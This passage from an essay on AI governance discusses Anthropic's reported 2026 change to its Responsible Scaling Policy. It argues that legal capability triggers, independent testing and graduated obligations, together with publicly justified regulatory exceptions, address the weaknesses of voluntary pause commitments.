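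In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing protections and gave two reasons for the change: it would fall behind if it paused and its competitors did not, and the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. Karnofsky adds that the policy wrongly assumed a single line between safe and dangerous. He expects a long period in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

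These are good reasons to doubt that companies will keep burdensome self-imposed commitments, but they are weaker objections to legal triggers. A law can apply to every developer at once, so a company that complies does not fall behind its domestic competitors, though it may still lose ground to foreign ones. An independent body can run the tests and announce the results, which removes most of a company's incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. A series of modest steps also suits a long period of uncertainty better than a single threshold that triggers a very burdensome duty.

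Fixed triggers still cannot cover every case. One based only on a model's ability to exploit unknown flaws would have taken effect in April 2026 but missed the cheap models that attackers used that autumn. A regulator therefore needs some power to depart from its published rules. It could be required to state publicly which rule it is setting aside, what new evidence justifies this and when the exception will end, so that a court or legislature can check whether the evidence is new.
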